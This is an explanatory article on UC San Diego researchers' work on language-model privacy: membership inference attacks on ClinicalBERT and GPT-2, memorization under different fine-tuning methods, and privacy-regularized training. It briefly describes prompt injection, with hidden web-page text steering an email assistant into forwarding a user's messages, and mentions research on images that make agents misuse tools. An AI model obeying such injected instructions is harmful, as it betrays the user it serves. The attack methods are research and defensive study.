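# Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick's work with security researchers on language-model privacy and robustness

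## Who took part, and how did a language-processing group come to study security?

Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego. He works on natural language processing, and most of his research is about finding hidden structure in text, historical documents and music. Since about 2020 he has also written a handful of papers with privacy and security researchers. Some are about what a language model reveals about its training texts, and others are about how an outsider can use a model's tools to attack the person using it. Niloofar Mireshghallah, his doctoral student until 2023, is a coauthor of nearly all these papers. She had already worked on privacy when she joined the group, which is probably the main reason the group does security research.

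### The basic ideas

In the seminar talk *Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large Language Models*, Mireshghallah (2023) defined a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In her example, a model given "The students opened their" assigns a fair amount of probability to "exams", "laptops" and "books" as the next word, and almost none to "rainfall". An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked language model, such as BERT, fills in hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Many then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller and often private dataset, such as a hospital's notes or a company's email.

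The loss is a number that is high when a model finds a text improbable and low when it finds it probable. For an autoregressive model and a text of n words, the usual formula is

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word n | all earlier words)]

A word that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total before the division by n, and a word given one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so they tend to end up with a lower loss than similar texts that the model was not trained on.

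Part of that drop comes from learning about the language in general, and the rest comes from memorization, the model's retention of specific training examples. In serious cases, an outsider can extract those examples. Researchers have recovered full training examples from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers.

A membership inference attack is a weaker test that tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the text and calls the text a member if the loss is below some threshold. If an attacker tries this on 1,000 texts from the training data and 1,000 from outside it, and flags 700 of the first group and 200 of the second, the false positive rate (the share of outside texts wrongly called members) is 20%. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but also catches fewer true members. The AUC summarizes performance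 over all thresholds as the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Two attacks with the same AUC can still differ considerably at very low false positive rates, which an attacker needs when wrongly calling a text a member would have serious consequences.

Any such result depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. An attacker who has a copy of the model can do much more than one who can only send it text and read its answers. When the target is an LLM agent, a language model that can operate tools such as a browser or email, the attacker may be someone who controls a web page or image that the agent will process. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, such as hidden text on a web page that gets an email assistant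 to forward the user's messages.

### A small share of the group's work

Berg-Kirkpatrick earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley and was an assistant professor of language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University before he moved to San Diego in 2018, according to UC San Diego's *Taylor D. Berg-Kirkpatrick* profile. His group, BergLab, describes its focus as "unsupervised methods for deciphering hidden structure". Unsupervised methods learn without hand-labelled examples. Members of the group have tried to work out which typesetter set which pages of Shakespeare's First Folio, to identify clandestine printers from damaged pieces of type, and to tell apart the scribes who wrote Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece. A large share of the group's papers is about music, including how to generate it and how to separate a recording into its instruments. In 2022 Berg-Kirkpatrick won a National Science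 Foundation CAREER grant, an award for early-career faculty, to model how languages evolve.

BergLab's publication list runs from 2016 to early 2024 and has 95 distinct papers. Five of them, about one in twenty, are plainly about privacy or security. They cover a way of training language models to leak less (2021), membership inference against masked language models (2022), memorization during fine-tuning (2022), a second kind of membership inference (2023), and images that make a model misuse its tools (2023). A broader count would include a sixth, on detecting machine-written text. Mireshghallah is an author of all six. Another attack paper, from late 2024, came out too late for the list.

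### Mireshghallah's route from hardware to text

Mireshghallah published under her legal name, Fatemehsadat or Fatemeh, for most of her doctorate, so she appears under two names in the literature. She trained as a computer engineer at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, where she worked on fault tolerance in real-time systems, and arrived in San Diego in September 2018. She joined Hadi Esmaeilzadeh's ACT Lab, and her CV lists him as her adviser for her first two years.

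Her best-known project there was Shredder, which she presented in March 2020 at ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems, with Mohammadkazem Taram, Ali Jalali, Dean Tullsen and Esmaeilzadeh. Shredder is designed for a setup in which a device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the intermediate result to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The server's operator could learn far more from that result than the task requires. Shredder adds noise to the result before it leaves the device, and learns the noise distribution so that the server can still classify the input correctly. A 2021 follow-up looked for the input features that a prediction needs, again to protect the rest.

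This protects the privacy of what a user sends to a model. Her work with Berg-Kirkpatrick mostly concerns the people whose writing went into the training data, who may never use the model.

The change of subject came in the summer of 2020, partly through Microsoft. She interned at Microsoft Research from June to September, with Robert Sim and Huseyin Inan as mentors, and joined Berg-Kirkpatrick's group in August. In September she gave a talk at Microsoft titled "Private Text Generation through Regularization". The first privacy paper she wrote with Berg-Kirkpatrick, in 2021, is also on regularization for privacy, and its other four authors include Sim and Inan. She seems to have brought the project from the internship, or at least worked on it in both places at once.

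She then worked at Microsoft three more times. The first of these stints led to a paper with Berg-Kirkpatrick on personalized sentiment analysis. Her work with Microsoft's algorithms group in early 2022 led to a paper on compressing models under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces. A longer stay at Microsoft Semantic Machines, from June 2022 to July 2023, led to one on adapting semantic parsers privately. Berg-Kirkpatrick is not an author of the last two papers, so she did some of her formal privacy work from these years outside his group.

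Berg-Kirkpatrick's earlier research also influenced their joint work. He had worked on rewriting text in a different style before she arrived, and in 2021 the two published a method for obscuring stylistic traces in text so that a classifier treats different groups of writers more fairly. Obscuring those traces also hides something about the writer.

She defended her thesis, *Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large Language Models*, in April 2023. In the first chapter she looks for ways that language models leak information, and in the second she proposes protections. In the third she uses controlled generation and revision of text to remedy biased output and hide demographic attributes, so "safety" in the title covers both privacy and fairness. In the abstract she argues that text anyone can scrape from the web is not always text that its subject meant to be public, so training only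 on public data does not settle the privacy question. This argument bears on all the later work.

She then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, advised by Yejin Choi and Yulia Tsvetkov, and from May to November 2025 was a research scientist in the alignment group of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Mireshghallah then joined the AI start-up humans& and gave autumn 2026 as the start of an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon. One version of her CV dates the professorship from August 2025 but still calls it "Incoming", so that seems to be the date she was appointed, not the date she moved. CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, expected her in August 2026, in both the Engineering and Public Policy department and the Language Technologies Institute. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Niloofar Mireshghallah*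 page listed her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. She has very likely started, though neither page confirms the day.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also published her reasons for caring about the existential safety of AI. She comes from Iran, and writes that having seen state surveillance first-hand makes the prospect of more capable AI being used for it "personal to me, not abstract". Berg-Kirkpatrick appears to have given no talk or interview about this work or AI risk. The one podcast appearance in his group's news, from November 2019, is about historical documents.

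### Two sets of collaborators

The table lists the six papers with their authors in the published order. In computer science, the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work, although the convention is loose.

| Subject | Where and when | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models to leak less | NAACL, June 2021 | Mireshghallah, Inan, Hasegawa, Rühle, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Sim |
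| Membership inference against masked language models | EMNLP, December 2022 | Mireshghallah, Goyal, Uniyal, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Shokri |
| Memorization during fine-tuning | EMNLP, December 2022 | Mireshghallah, Uniyal, T. Wang, Evans, Berg-Kirkpatrick |
| Membership inference by neighbourhood comparison | Findings of ACL, July 2023 | Mattern, Mireshghallah, Jin, Schölkopf, Sachan, Berg-Kirkpatrick |
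| Detecting machine-written text | EACL, March 2024 | Mireshghallah, Mattern, Gao, Shokri, Berg-Kirkpatrick |
| Images that make models misuse tools | Preprint, October 2023 | Fu, Z. Wang, Li, Gupta, Mireshghallah, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Fernandes |

Berg-Kirkpatrick is the last author on three of the six papers. On the other three, the last author is from Microsoft, the National University of Singapore or a security group at San Diego. The first five papers appeared at language-processing conferences, so their first readers included more people who build language models than people who attack systems for a living.

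Berg-Kirkpatrick's most frequent outside collaborator on privacy is Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore. Mireshghallah gave an invited talk at that university in November 2021, a year before she and Shokri published their first paper with Berg-Kirkpatrick. She and Shokri also wrote together without Berg-Kirkpatrick, in 2022 on what it would mean for a language model to preserve privacy, and again in 2024. David Evans and Tianhao Wang of the University of Virginia joined for the fine-tuning paper. Evans had been interested in the subject for longer. He was on the committee for Bargav Jayaraman's thesis about inference attacks on machine learning, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *privacy preserving machine learning* page. He later worked with Mireshghallah, without Berg-Kirkpatrick, on a test of whether membership inference works on large language models.

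Mireshghallah and Kartik Goyal were among the few students on these papers who came from Berg-Kirkpatrick's own group. Goyal defended his thesis in July 2021 and left for TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago. He had worked with Berg-Kirkpatrick on the probability models implicit in masked language models, which made him a natural coauthor for an attack on such models. Archit Uniyal was an undergraduate at Panjab University and Justus Mattern at RWTH Aachen, and Mireshghallah lists both among the students she mentored. Uniyal went on to a doctorate at Virginia, where Evans and Wang work.

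The attack papers came from a different set of collaborators. Xiaohan Fu is the first author, and Earlence Fernandes and Rajesh Gupta are professors at UC San Diego. Mireshghallah had already left for Washington when the 2023 preprint appeared, and her place in the middle of the author list suggests a supporting role. Fu, Zihan Wang and Shuheng Li do not appear in the group's announcements of thesis defences, which run to April 2024, or in Mireshghallah's mentoring record. With Fu listed first and Fernandes last, this looks like a security project that a language-processing researcher joined.

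### The link to Kamalika Chaudhuri

UC San Diego already had a prominent privacy researcher, Kamalika Chaudhuri, when Berg-Kirkpatrick arrived. She joined the computer science faculty in July 2010, according to the university's *Faculty Profiles*, and is now an adjunct professor there. She has published on differential privacy since the 2000s, so a reader might expect that she led the group to study privacy.

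Berg-Kirkpatrick has little documented connection to Chaudhuri. Her publication list, which runs from 2003 to 2026, has no paper with him, but he sat on the committee she chaired for Casey Meehan's doctoral thesis, *The Primacy of Applied Privacy* (2023). In one chapter, Meehan represents a private document as a list of numbers, picked randomly from the representations of public documents so that changing any one sentence of the private document would barely alter the odds of each pick. A language researcher would be an obvious person to ask to examine that work, and colleagues in a department routinely serve on such committees. Chaudhuri's only joint paper with Mireshghallah, on what AI systems with long-term memory reveal about their users, dates from 2026, three years after Mireshghallah finished her doctorate.

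## How can one tell whether a text was in a model's training data?

In 2021, masked language models looked fairly safe to train on private text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, attacked several models trained on hospital notes. Their simplest attack flagged a text as a member of the training data if its loss was below the average loss on that data. They measured leakage as the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged, so random guessing scores zero. Even attacks that used the models' internal values scored no higher than 7% on single texts, and the masked models leaked less than GPT-2. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tried simple methods of extracting patient information from BERT models trained on such notes but recovered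 nothing meaningful.

At her thesis defence, Mireshghallah asked whether these results meant that masked models memorize less than autoregressive ones, or that researchers needed stronger attacks. The answer would matter to a hospital deciding whether to release a model. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues argued in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that the attacks were weak.

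### Comparing the model with a second one

A text's loss depends on how hard the text is to predict and on whether the model memorized it. Any medical model will assign a low loss to a stock phrase. An unusual prescription may keep a high loss even after the model has trained on it, so an attack that uses only loss will miss it.

The solution is to measure the text's difficulty separately, using a reference model that was not trained on it. The first three rows below are from Mireshghallah's defence. The fourth is invented to show what happens with an easy text that was not in the training data.

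| Text | In the training data? | Target loss | Reference loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr. Smith has type 2 diabetes" | Yes | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| "Mr. Smith has fever" | Yes | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A sentence about his haloperidol dose | Yes | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| "Mr. Smith has a cough" (invented) | No | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the attacker flags every sentence with a target loss below 5, they miss the haloperidol sentence, which is probably the most sensitive of the four, and wrongly flag the cough sentence. If they instead flag every sentence with a difference below −0.5, they classify all four correctly.

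### Getting a probability out of a masked model

Statisticians would call this comparison a likelihood ratio test. For a text s, the attacker computes

L(s) = log [p_reference(s) / p_target(s)]

and calls s a member if L(s) is below a threshold, meaning that the target finds the text unusually probable. With GPT-2 this is easy, because multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole text. A masked model only gives probabilities for hidden words, and those need not add up to a probability for the whole sentence.

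*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. Take a language with two words, a and b, and sentences of length two. Suppose that when a model fills in the first word, it gives a 99% probability to the word that matches the second, but when it fills in the second word, it gives a and b 50% each. The first prediction implies that the two words nearly always match, while the second implies that they are independent, so no probability distribution over the four possible sentences fits both.

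Their way around this was to treat the masked model as an energy model. Each sentence gets an energy E(s), a number that is low for plausible sentences, and its probability is

p(s) = exp(−E(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible sentence. Nobody can compute Z for a real language. Goyal and his coauthors wanted to generate sentences from BERT and to translate with masked models, and they used a sampling method that only needs the ratio of two sentences' probabilities, so that Z cancels.

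In the attack there are two models, so there are two different Zs, but they turn out to be harmless too. Substituting the energy formula into the test gives

L(s) = E_target(s) − E_reference(s) + (log Z_target − log Z_reference)

The bracketed term is the same for every text, so the attacker can ignore it and adjust the threshold to compensate. To estimate the energy, Mireshghallah and colleagues hid a random 15% of the words, added up −log p for each hidden word, and averaged the totals over ten random choices of which words to hide. This is roughly the loss that masked models train on, so the test subtracts one loss from another, as in the table above.

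Viewing BERT as an energy model makes the difference a likelihood ratio, which gives a reason to expect that subtraction to work, though someone could have tried it without the theory. This view is an interpretation of BERT, and Goyal and colleagues were clear that BERT's fill-in probabilities do not match the ones their energy model implies. Even so, this is the clearest case in Berg-Kirkpatrick's security work of an idea from language processing being applied to security. He and Goyal developed it for generating text and later, with others, used it for an attack.

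### What the attack found in hospital notes

Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked ClinicalBERT models that Lehman's group had trained on MIMIC-III, a set of about 1.2 million hospital records from 46,520 patients. The records had made-up names in place of the real ones. For each test, Mireshghallah's team took 4,072 text sequences from the training data and 4,072 from patients whose records Lehman's group had held out. In a second version, the sequences from outside the training data came from i2b2, a separate collection of medical notes. The reference model was a BERT trained on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Mireshghallah's team trained no models of their own, and the computation took 18 hours on one graphics card.

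Against the held-out MIMIC-III notes, the AUC rose from 0.66 with loss alone to 0.90 with the reference model. At a false positive rate of 10%, the share of members caught rose from 15.6% to 79.2%. At 1%, it rose from 1.1% to 60.4%, which the paper describes as 51 times more powerful (the rounded figures give about 55). The 60.4% is a better guide to the danger than the multiple, which is so large mainly because the loss-only attack caught barely more than the 1% that random flagging would catch.

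The reference model also worked as intended in another experiment, on a model that Lehman's group had trained with the patient's name at the start of every sentence. The names made the sentences harder to predict, so the loss attack's AUC fell to 0.56. The reference-based attack's AUC rose to 0.96 because the names were much harder to predict for the reference model than for the target.

Replacing the PubMed reference model with an ordinary BERT model lowered the AUC only from 0.900 to 0.883, although the share of members caught at a 10% false positive rate fell from 79.2% to 71.5%. Pooling all of a patient's notes made a bigger difference, allowing the attack to identify patients, rather than single texts, with an AUC of 0.992.

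### Doing without the reference model

An attacker may have no suitable reference model, especially in medicine, where public data that resembles the private data is scarce. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replaced it with slightly altered copies of the text, which they called neighbours. If x is the text and x₁ to xₙ are its neighbours, the score is

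score(x) = loss(x) − (1/n) × [loss(x₁) + … + loss(xₙ)]

with every loss taken from the target model. A neighbour should be about as hard as the original but was almost certainly not in the training data. If the model finds the original much easier than its neighbours, the likely reason is memorization, so a low score means "member".

The researchers used BERT to make 100 neighbours of each text, each with one word replaced. If the word were hidden completely, BERT could change "The movie was great" to "The movie was bad", which may not be an equally likely sentence. They therefore left the word in place but scrambled most of its internal representation, so that BERT still had some information about its meaning. Replacing two or three words instead of one roughly halved the share of training texts correctly identified in the news data.

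The targets were copies of GPT-2 that the researchers had fine-tuned on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. The table shows the share of training texts detected at a 1% false positive rate, with the AUC in brackets. The third row uses the better result from two reference models for each measure.

| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.5% (0.64) | 2.1% (0.60) | 1.1% (0.52) |
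| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% (0.76) | 5.7% (0.75) | 1.2% (0.54) |
| Reference trained on similar public data | 4.9% (0.78) | 6.6% (0.81) | not tested |
| Neighbourhood | 8.3% (0.79) | 7.4% (0.77) | 2.3% (0.62) |
| Reference trained on the same source | 18.9% (0.94) | 13.9% (0.89) | 11.7% (0.90) |

The neighbourhood attack identified more members than any attack with a realistic reference model, though one of those had a higher AUC on tweets. The paper calls it competitive with an attack whose reference model was trained on the same source as the target, which is generous, because at a 1% false positive rate it identified less than half as many members in the news data and a fifth as many on Wikipedia. It was ahead on news at a 0.01% rate, but with 60,000 non-members that rate allows only six false positives, so the comparison is fragile.

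A related signal can identify text that a machine wrote. Changing a few words of a language model's own output tends to make the text less likely under that model, much as it does with memorized text. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, computed log p(x) minus the average log p of the altered copies. This is essentially the neighbourhood score with its sign reversed, so a high value indicates machine-written text. They wanted to detect text from a generator they could not inspect, so they took the probabilities from a different model. Small models did this best. OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, distinguished the ChatGPT text of the time from human writing with an AUC of 0.81, while the larger OPT-6.7B got 0.58. The larger model also gave human writing a high probability, and favoured machine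 text mainly when it came from models of its own size or above. A machine-written text could therefore presumably look like a member to the neighbourhood attack without having been in the training data.

### Texts seen once in pretraining

The models in both attack papers were trained on datasets that were fairly small by the standards of large models. The largest language models train on trillions of words and usually go over most of them about once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether the attacks still work on such models. Mireshghallah worked on this test with Evans, and one of the five attacks it covered was the neighbourhood attack, which she had helped to develop.

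The attacks targeted the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. On the Pile as a whole, attacks on the largest model had AUCs of 0.513 using loss alone, 0.511 for the neighbourhood attack and 0.558 for a reference-based attack. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6.

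One of Duan and colleagues' two explanations is that a model trained about once on each text in a huge dataset has little chance to memorize any particular one. They noted that the earlier successes, including the hospital-notes paper, involved fine-tuning or masked models that had trained on their data more than ten times over. ClinicalBERT's training was technically pretraining, but for this purpose it was more like fine-tuning.

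The other explanation is that members and non-members overlap. About a third of all seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test texts also occurred somewhere in the training data, which makes it unclear what counts as a "non-member". Changing a single word in a training text usually made the attacks call it a non-member, even though it gave away nearly all the same information. For someone worried about a leaked product launch date, a paraphrase is as bad as the original. The neighbourhood attack depends on this sensitivity to small changes, since it needs the altered copies to look new to the model.

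### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Other researchers had reported much better results on pretraining data, often because their members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. For example, the members in *WikiMIA*, a widely used test set, are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, while the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023 (*CheckMIABench*, 2026). An attack can do well on this test set by detecting new names and events. When Duan and colleagues used newer Wikipedia articles as their non-members, the AUC of the reference-based attack on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

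In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences by building a test set with members and non-members matched on wording and, where possible, on quality and date. A simple classifier trained only on the words of each text, without using the language model, scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Among the attacks that needed no labelled examples, the best was one of the simplest, which divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed some attacks' AUCs by as much as 0.42.

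This criticism mostly doesn't affect the main results in the two earlier papers, because their non-members came from the same source as their members. The i2b2 version of the hospital test is more vulnerable to it. Loss alone had an AUC of 0.81 in that version, compared with 0.66 using the held-out MIMIC-III notes, and some of that gain probably came from differences between the two collections of notes.

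### How good could an attack on pretraining data be?

Attacks on pretraining data might still have failed because they were weak, as in 2021. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), again including Mireshghallah, investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They pretrained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters. Each reference model trained on a random half of the available texts, so for any text they had many models that had trained on it and many that hadn't. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses from both groups. They considered the 2022 paper's single reference model less precise, and using eight reference models instead of one raised the AUC by 13%.

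With 128 reference models, the attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained on its data once in the usual way. It reached 0.797 on a model trained on its data ten times. Earlier results were therefore poor partly because the attacks were weak, but this much stronger attack still fell well short of the results on hospital notes.

Hayes and colleagues also compared membership inference with extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that the membership attack was most confident about, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A successful membership attack can still expose someone, for example by confirming that their record is among a clinic's records, but it does not show that an outsider can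 extract the text from the model.

In the cleanest experiment so far, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) re-ran a late stage in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers had published the exact order of its training data. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to insert into the training data. The published model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

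For new documents inserted once, the attack using that reference had an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 3.8% of the members, although a refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%. Attacks without a reference had AUCs within 0.07 of guessing. When scientific papers were inserted repeatedly, the attack began to identify most members somewhere between four and eight insertions.

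Evidence also builds up quickly across documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large models only when one tests many documents together, and the hospital paper's results for whole patients suggested the same. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection. They needed 87 pairs when they used a more realistic reference, the published model from before that stage of training. A newspaper with a large archive could plausibly meet that requirement if it also had similar articles that it knew were not in the training data, but someone worried about one blog post could not.

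### Fine-tuning data is still exposed

Attacks on fine-tuning data have become much stronger. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) looked at where a model guesses the next word wrongly but still gives the true word an unusually high probability. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they identified 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 17.5% for the best earlier attack. Their AUC was 0.98, while the neighbourhood attack had reached 0.62 on similar data. The two AUCs aren't strictly comparable because the result depends heavily on how long the model was fine-tuned, but the gap is too wide to attribute to that with any confidence.

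*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) closely resembles the 2022 attack but targets diffusion language models, a newer kind of model. These generate text by filling in many hidden words at once, so they raise some of the same difficulties as BERT. Jun and No attacked two fine-tuned diffusion models, using the version of each from before fine-tuning as the reference. They hid the words that the model predicted with the least confidence and compared how well the two versions filled them in. The average AUCs were 0.902 and 0.942. Without the reference, they dropped to 0.609 and 0.638, slightly below what loss alone had achieved on the hospital notes.

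## What makes a model leak less, and is that enough for privacy?

Companies often fine-tune models on the text they most need to protect, such as customers' emails. They can use less computation by adjusting only some of the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), with Berg-Kirkpatrick as the last author, tested whether models with fewer adjustable parameters memorize less, as one would expect, and found a large exception.

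### Three ways to fine-tune GPT-2

The team used three methods to fine-tune GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of newspaper text) and 7,180 emails from the energy company Enron. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 124 million parameters. Head fine-tuning adjusts only the 38.6 million parameters in the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next word. The third method freezes the model and trains small modules, called adapters, added inside its layers. The team tried adapters with 7.1 million and 0.9 million parameters.

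They measured memorization in two ways. One was attack recall, the share of training texts that the reference-model attack identified at a 10% false positive rate. The reference model was GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Flagging texts at random would score 10%.

Exposure measures how close an attacker is to extracting a planted secret. The team added 50 copies of "the secret number is 940955" to the training data and looked at where that number ranked, by the model's probability, among all six-digit numbers:

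exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true number ranks first out of a million, the exposure is about 20 and an attacker can reliably extract it. At an exposure of 10, an attacker who tries the most probable numbers first would need about 1,000 guesses.

### Memorization continues after learning stops

After each of 20 passes through the data, the team compared attack recall with the model's perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 25 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

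Training went through three phases. At first perplexity fell while recall rose, so the model was learning and memorizing at the same time. Then perplexity levelled off but recall kept rising. Finally perplexity rose as the model overfitted, fitting its training texts at the expense of new ones.

Developers commonly stop training when held-out perplexity starts to rise. By then the model has gone through the whole second phase, memorizing more of the private data without improving at predicting new text. Earlier researchers had seen the same plateau in BERT classifiers and suggested that the stopping point within it mattered little, which is true for accuracy but not for privacy. In her thesis defence, Mireshghallah recommended "early early stopping", before the plateau. This is probably the study's most useful practical result, since it has almost no downside. The boundaries between phases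 are a matter of judgement, though, and the team placed the first one where the curve became much steeper.

### Why the head leaked most

The table gives figures from the study's preprint, *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022). The recall figures compare models with similar perplexities.

| Method | Parameters trained | Recall, Wikipedia | Exposure, Wikipedia | Exposure, Penn Treebank | Exposure, Enron |
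|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 124.4 million | 19.2% | 1.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Head only | 38.6 million | 81.6% | 10.8 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 16.8% | 14.5 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 15.2% | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Head fine-tuning trains less than a third as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but the attack identified over four times as many training texts. The team attributes this to the head having many parameters, all located where the model predicts the next word. When the adjustable parameters are spread through the network, the model learns faster and reaches a good perplexity before it has memorized as much.

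Some of their other experiments support this. With the head frozen, adjusting 42 million parameters spread over alternate blocks gave a better trade-off than adjusting 42 million in the first or second half of the network. But closeness to the output can't be the whole explanation. Recall was 21.3% when they trained only the last of GPT-2's 12 blocks, just below the head, and 22.2% when they trained only the first. A single block has less than a fifth as many parameters as the head, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of size from that of position.

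The two measures are not quite as consistent as the researchers say. On Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, the larger adapters had a higher exposure than the head. An exposure of 14.5 means an attacker would need only about 40 guesses to find the secret number. The results therefore favour full fine-tuning and the smaller adapters, but not adapters in general. Low recall shows only that this attack failed, and stronger ones now exist, such as the one by Ilić and colleagues.

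### Larger models and newer methods

Later work on larger models confirms only part of the pattern. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared head and full fine-tuning with LoRA and prompt-based methods. LoRA trains a small correction to some of the model's layers. Prompt-based methods leave the model unchanged and train a few artificial "words", or similar additions, that steer it. The table shows the AUC of a loss-only attack after five training passes through Wikipedia text.

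| Method | GPT-2, smallest | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | LLaMA 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Head only | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Prompt-based (three methods) | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |

Fine-tuning the head still leaked more than the lighter methods, but full fine-tuning leaked the most, which looks like the opposite of the 2022 result. However, Hou and colleagues trained every model for the same number of passes, while the 2022 team compared models of similar quality. Full fine-tuning learns quickly, so after five passes the model may be far into the phase where it only memorizes. Both results can be right, which would make full fine-tuning reasonably safe when training stops early but very unsafe when it follows a fixed schedule.

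The prompt-based results are more encouraging. On LLaMA 2, two of the three methods had lower perplexity than LoRA and an attack AUC no better than guessing. They leaked somewhat on a task that turns structured facts into sentences, where the loss attack's AUC reached 0.63. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, also found large differences between tasks, so a method that looks safe on one dataset may not be safe on another.

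### Training a model to forget who wrote what

Before the fine-tuning study, Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, had tried to make privacy part of the training objective. They reasoned that if a model's internal representation of a text doesn't indicate who wrote it, the model should be less able to reproduce that person's secrets. They therefore minimized

total loss = next-word loss + λ × privacy loss

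where λ sets how much predictive quality to give up for privacy.

They tried two versions of the privacy loss. The first uses a second network, called a discriminator, that tries to guess which of M authors wrote a text from the language model's representation of it, h. The discriminator trains to guess well, and the language model trains to make its guesses useless:

privacy loss = −(1/M) × [log p(author 1 | h) + … + log p(author M | h)]

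This is lowest when the discriminator considers every author equally likely. Making the discriminator wrong wouldn't be enough, because confidently ruling out the true author also reveals information.

The discriminator has to grow with the number of authors, so the second version does without one. It compares a text x with one by a different author and one by the same author:

privacy loss = ‖h(x) − h(different author)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(same author)‖²

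Minimizing this moves the representations of different authors' texts closer together and those of the same author's texts further apart.

The team compared these methods with differential privacy. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Adding a record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, but up to about 1,100 times as likely when ε = 7. Developers usually enforce such a limit by capping how much any one example can change the model at each step and then adding random noise.

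The experiments used a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, with emails from 100 people at one company and posts by 10,000 Reddit users. At similar perplexities, the new methods gave secrets that a user repeated more than nine times a lower exposure than the noise-based training did, and both approaches protected rarer secrets about equally well. Training took 1.06 and 1.8 times as long as normal with the new methods, and 16 times as long with noise. The new methods were also fairer to people who had written little. With noise, the loss of quality was 29 perplexity points greater for the five users with the least text than for the five with the most, compared with a gap of 7 points with the new methods.

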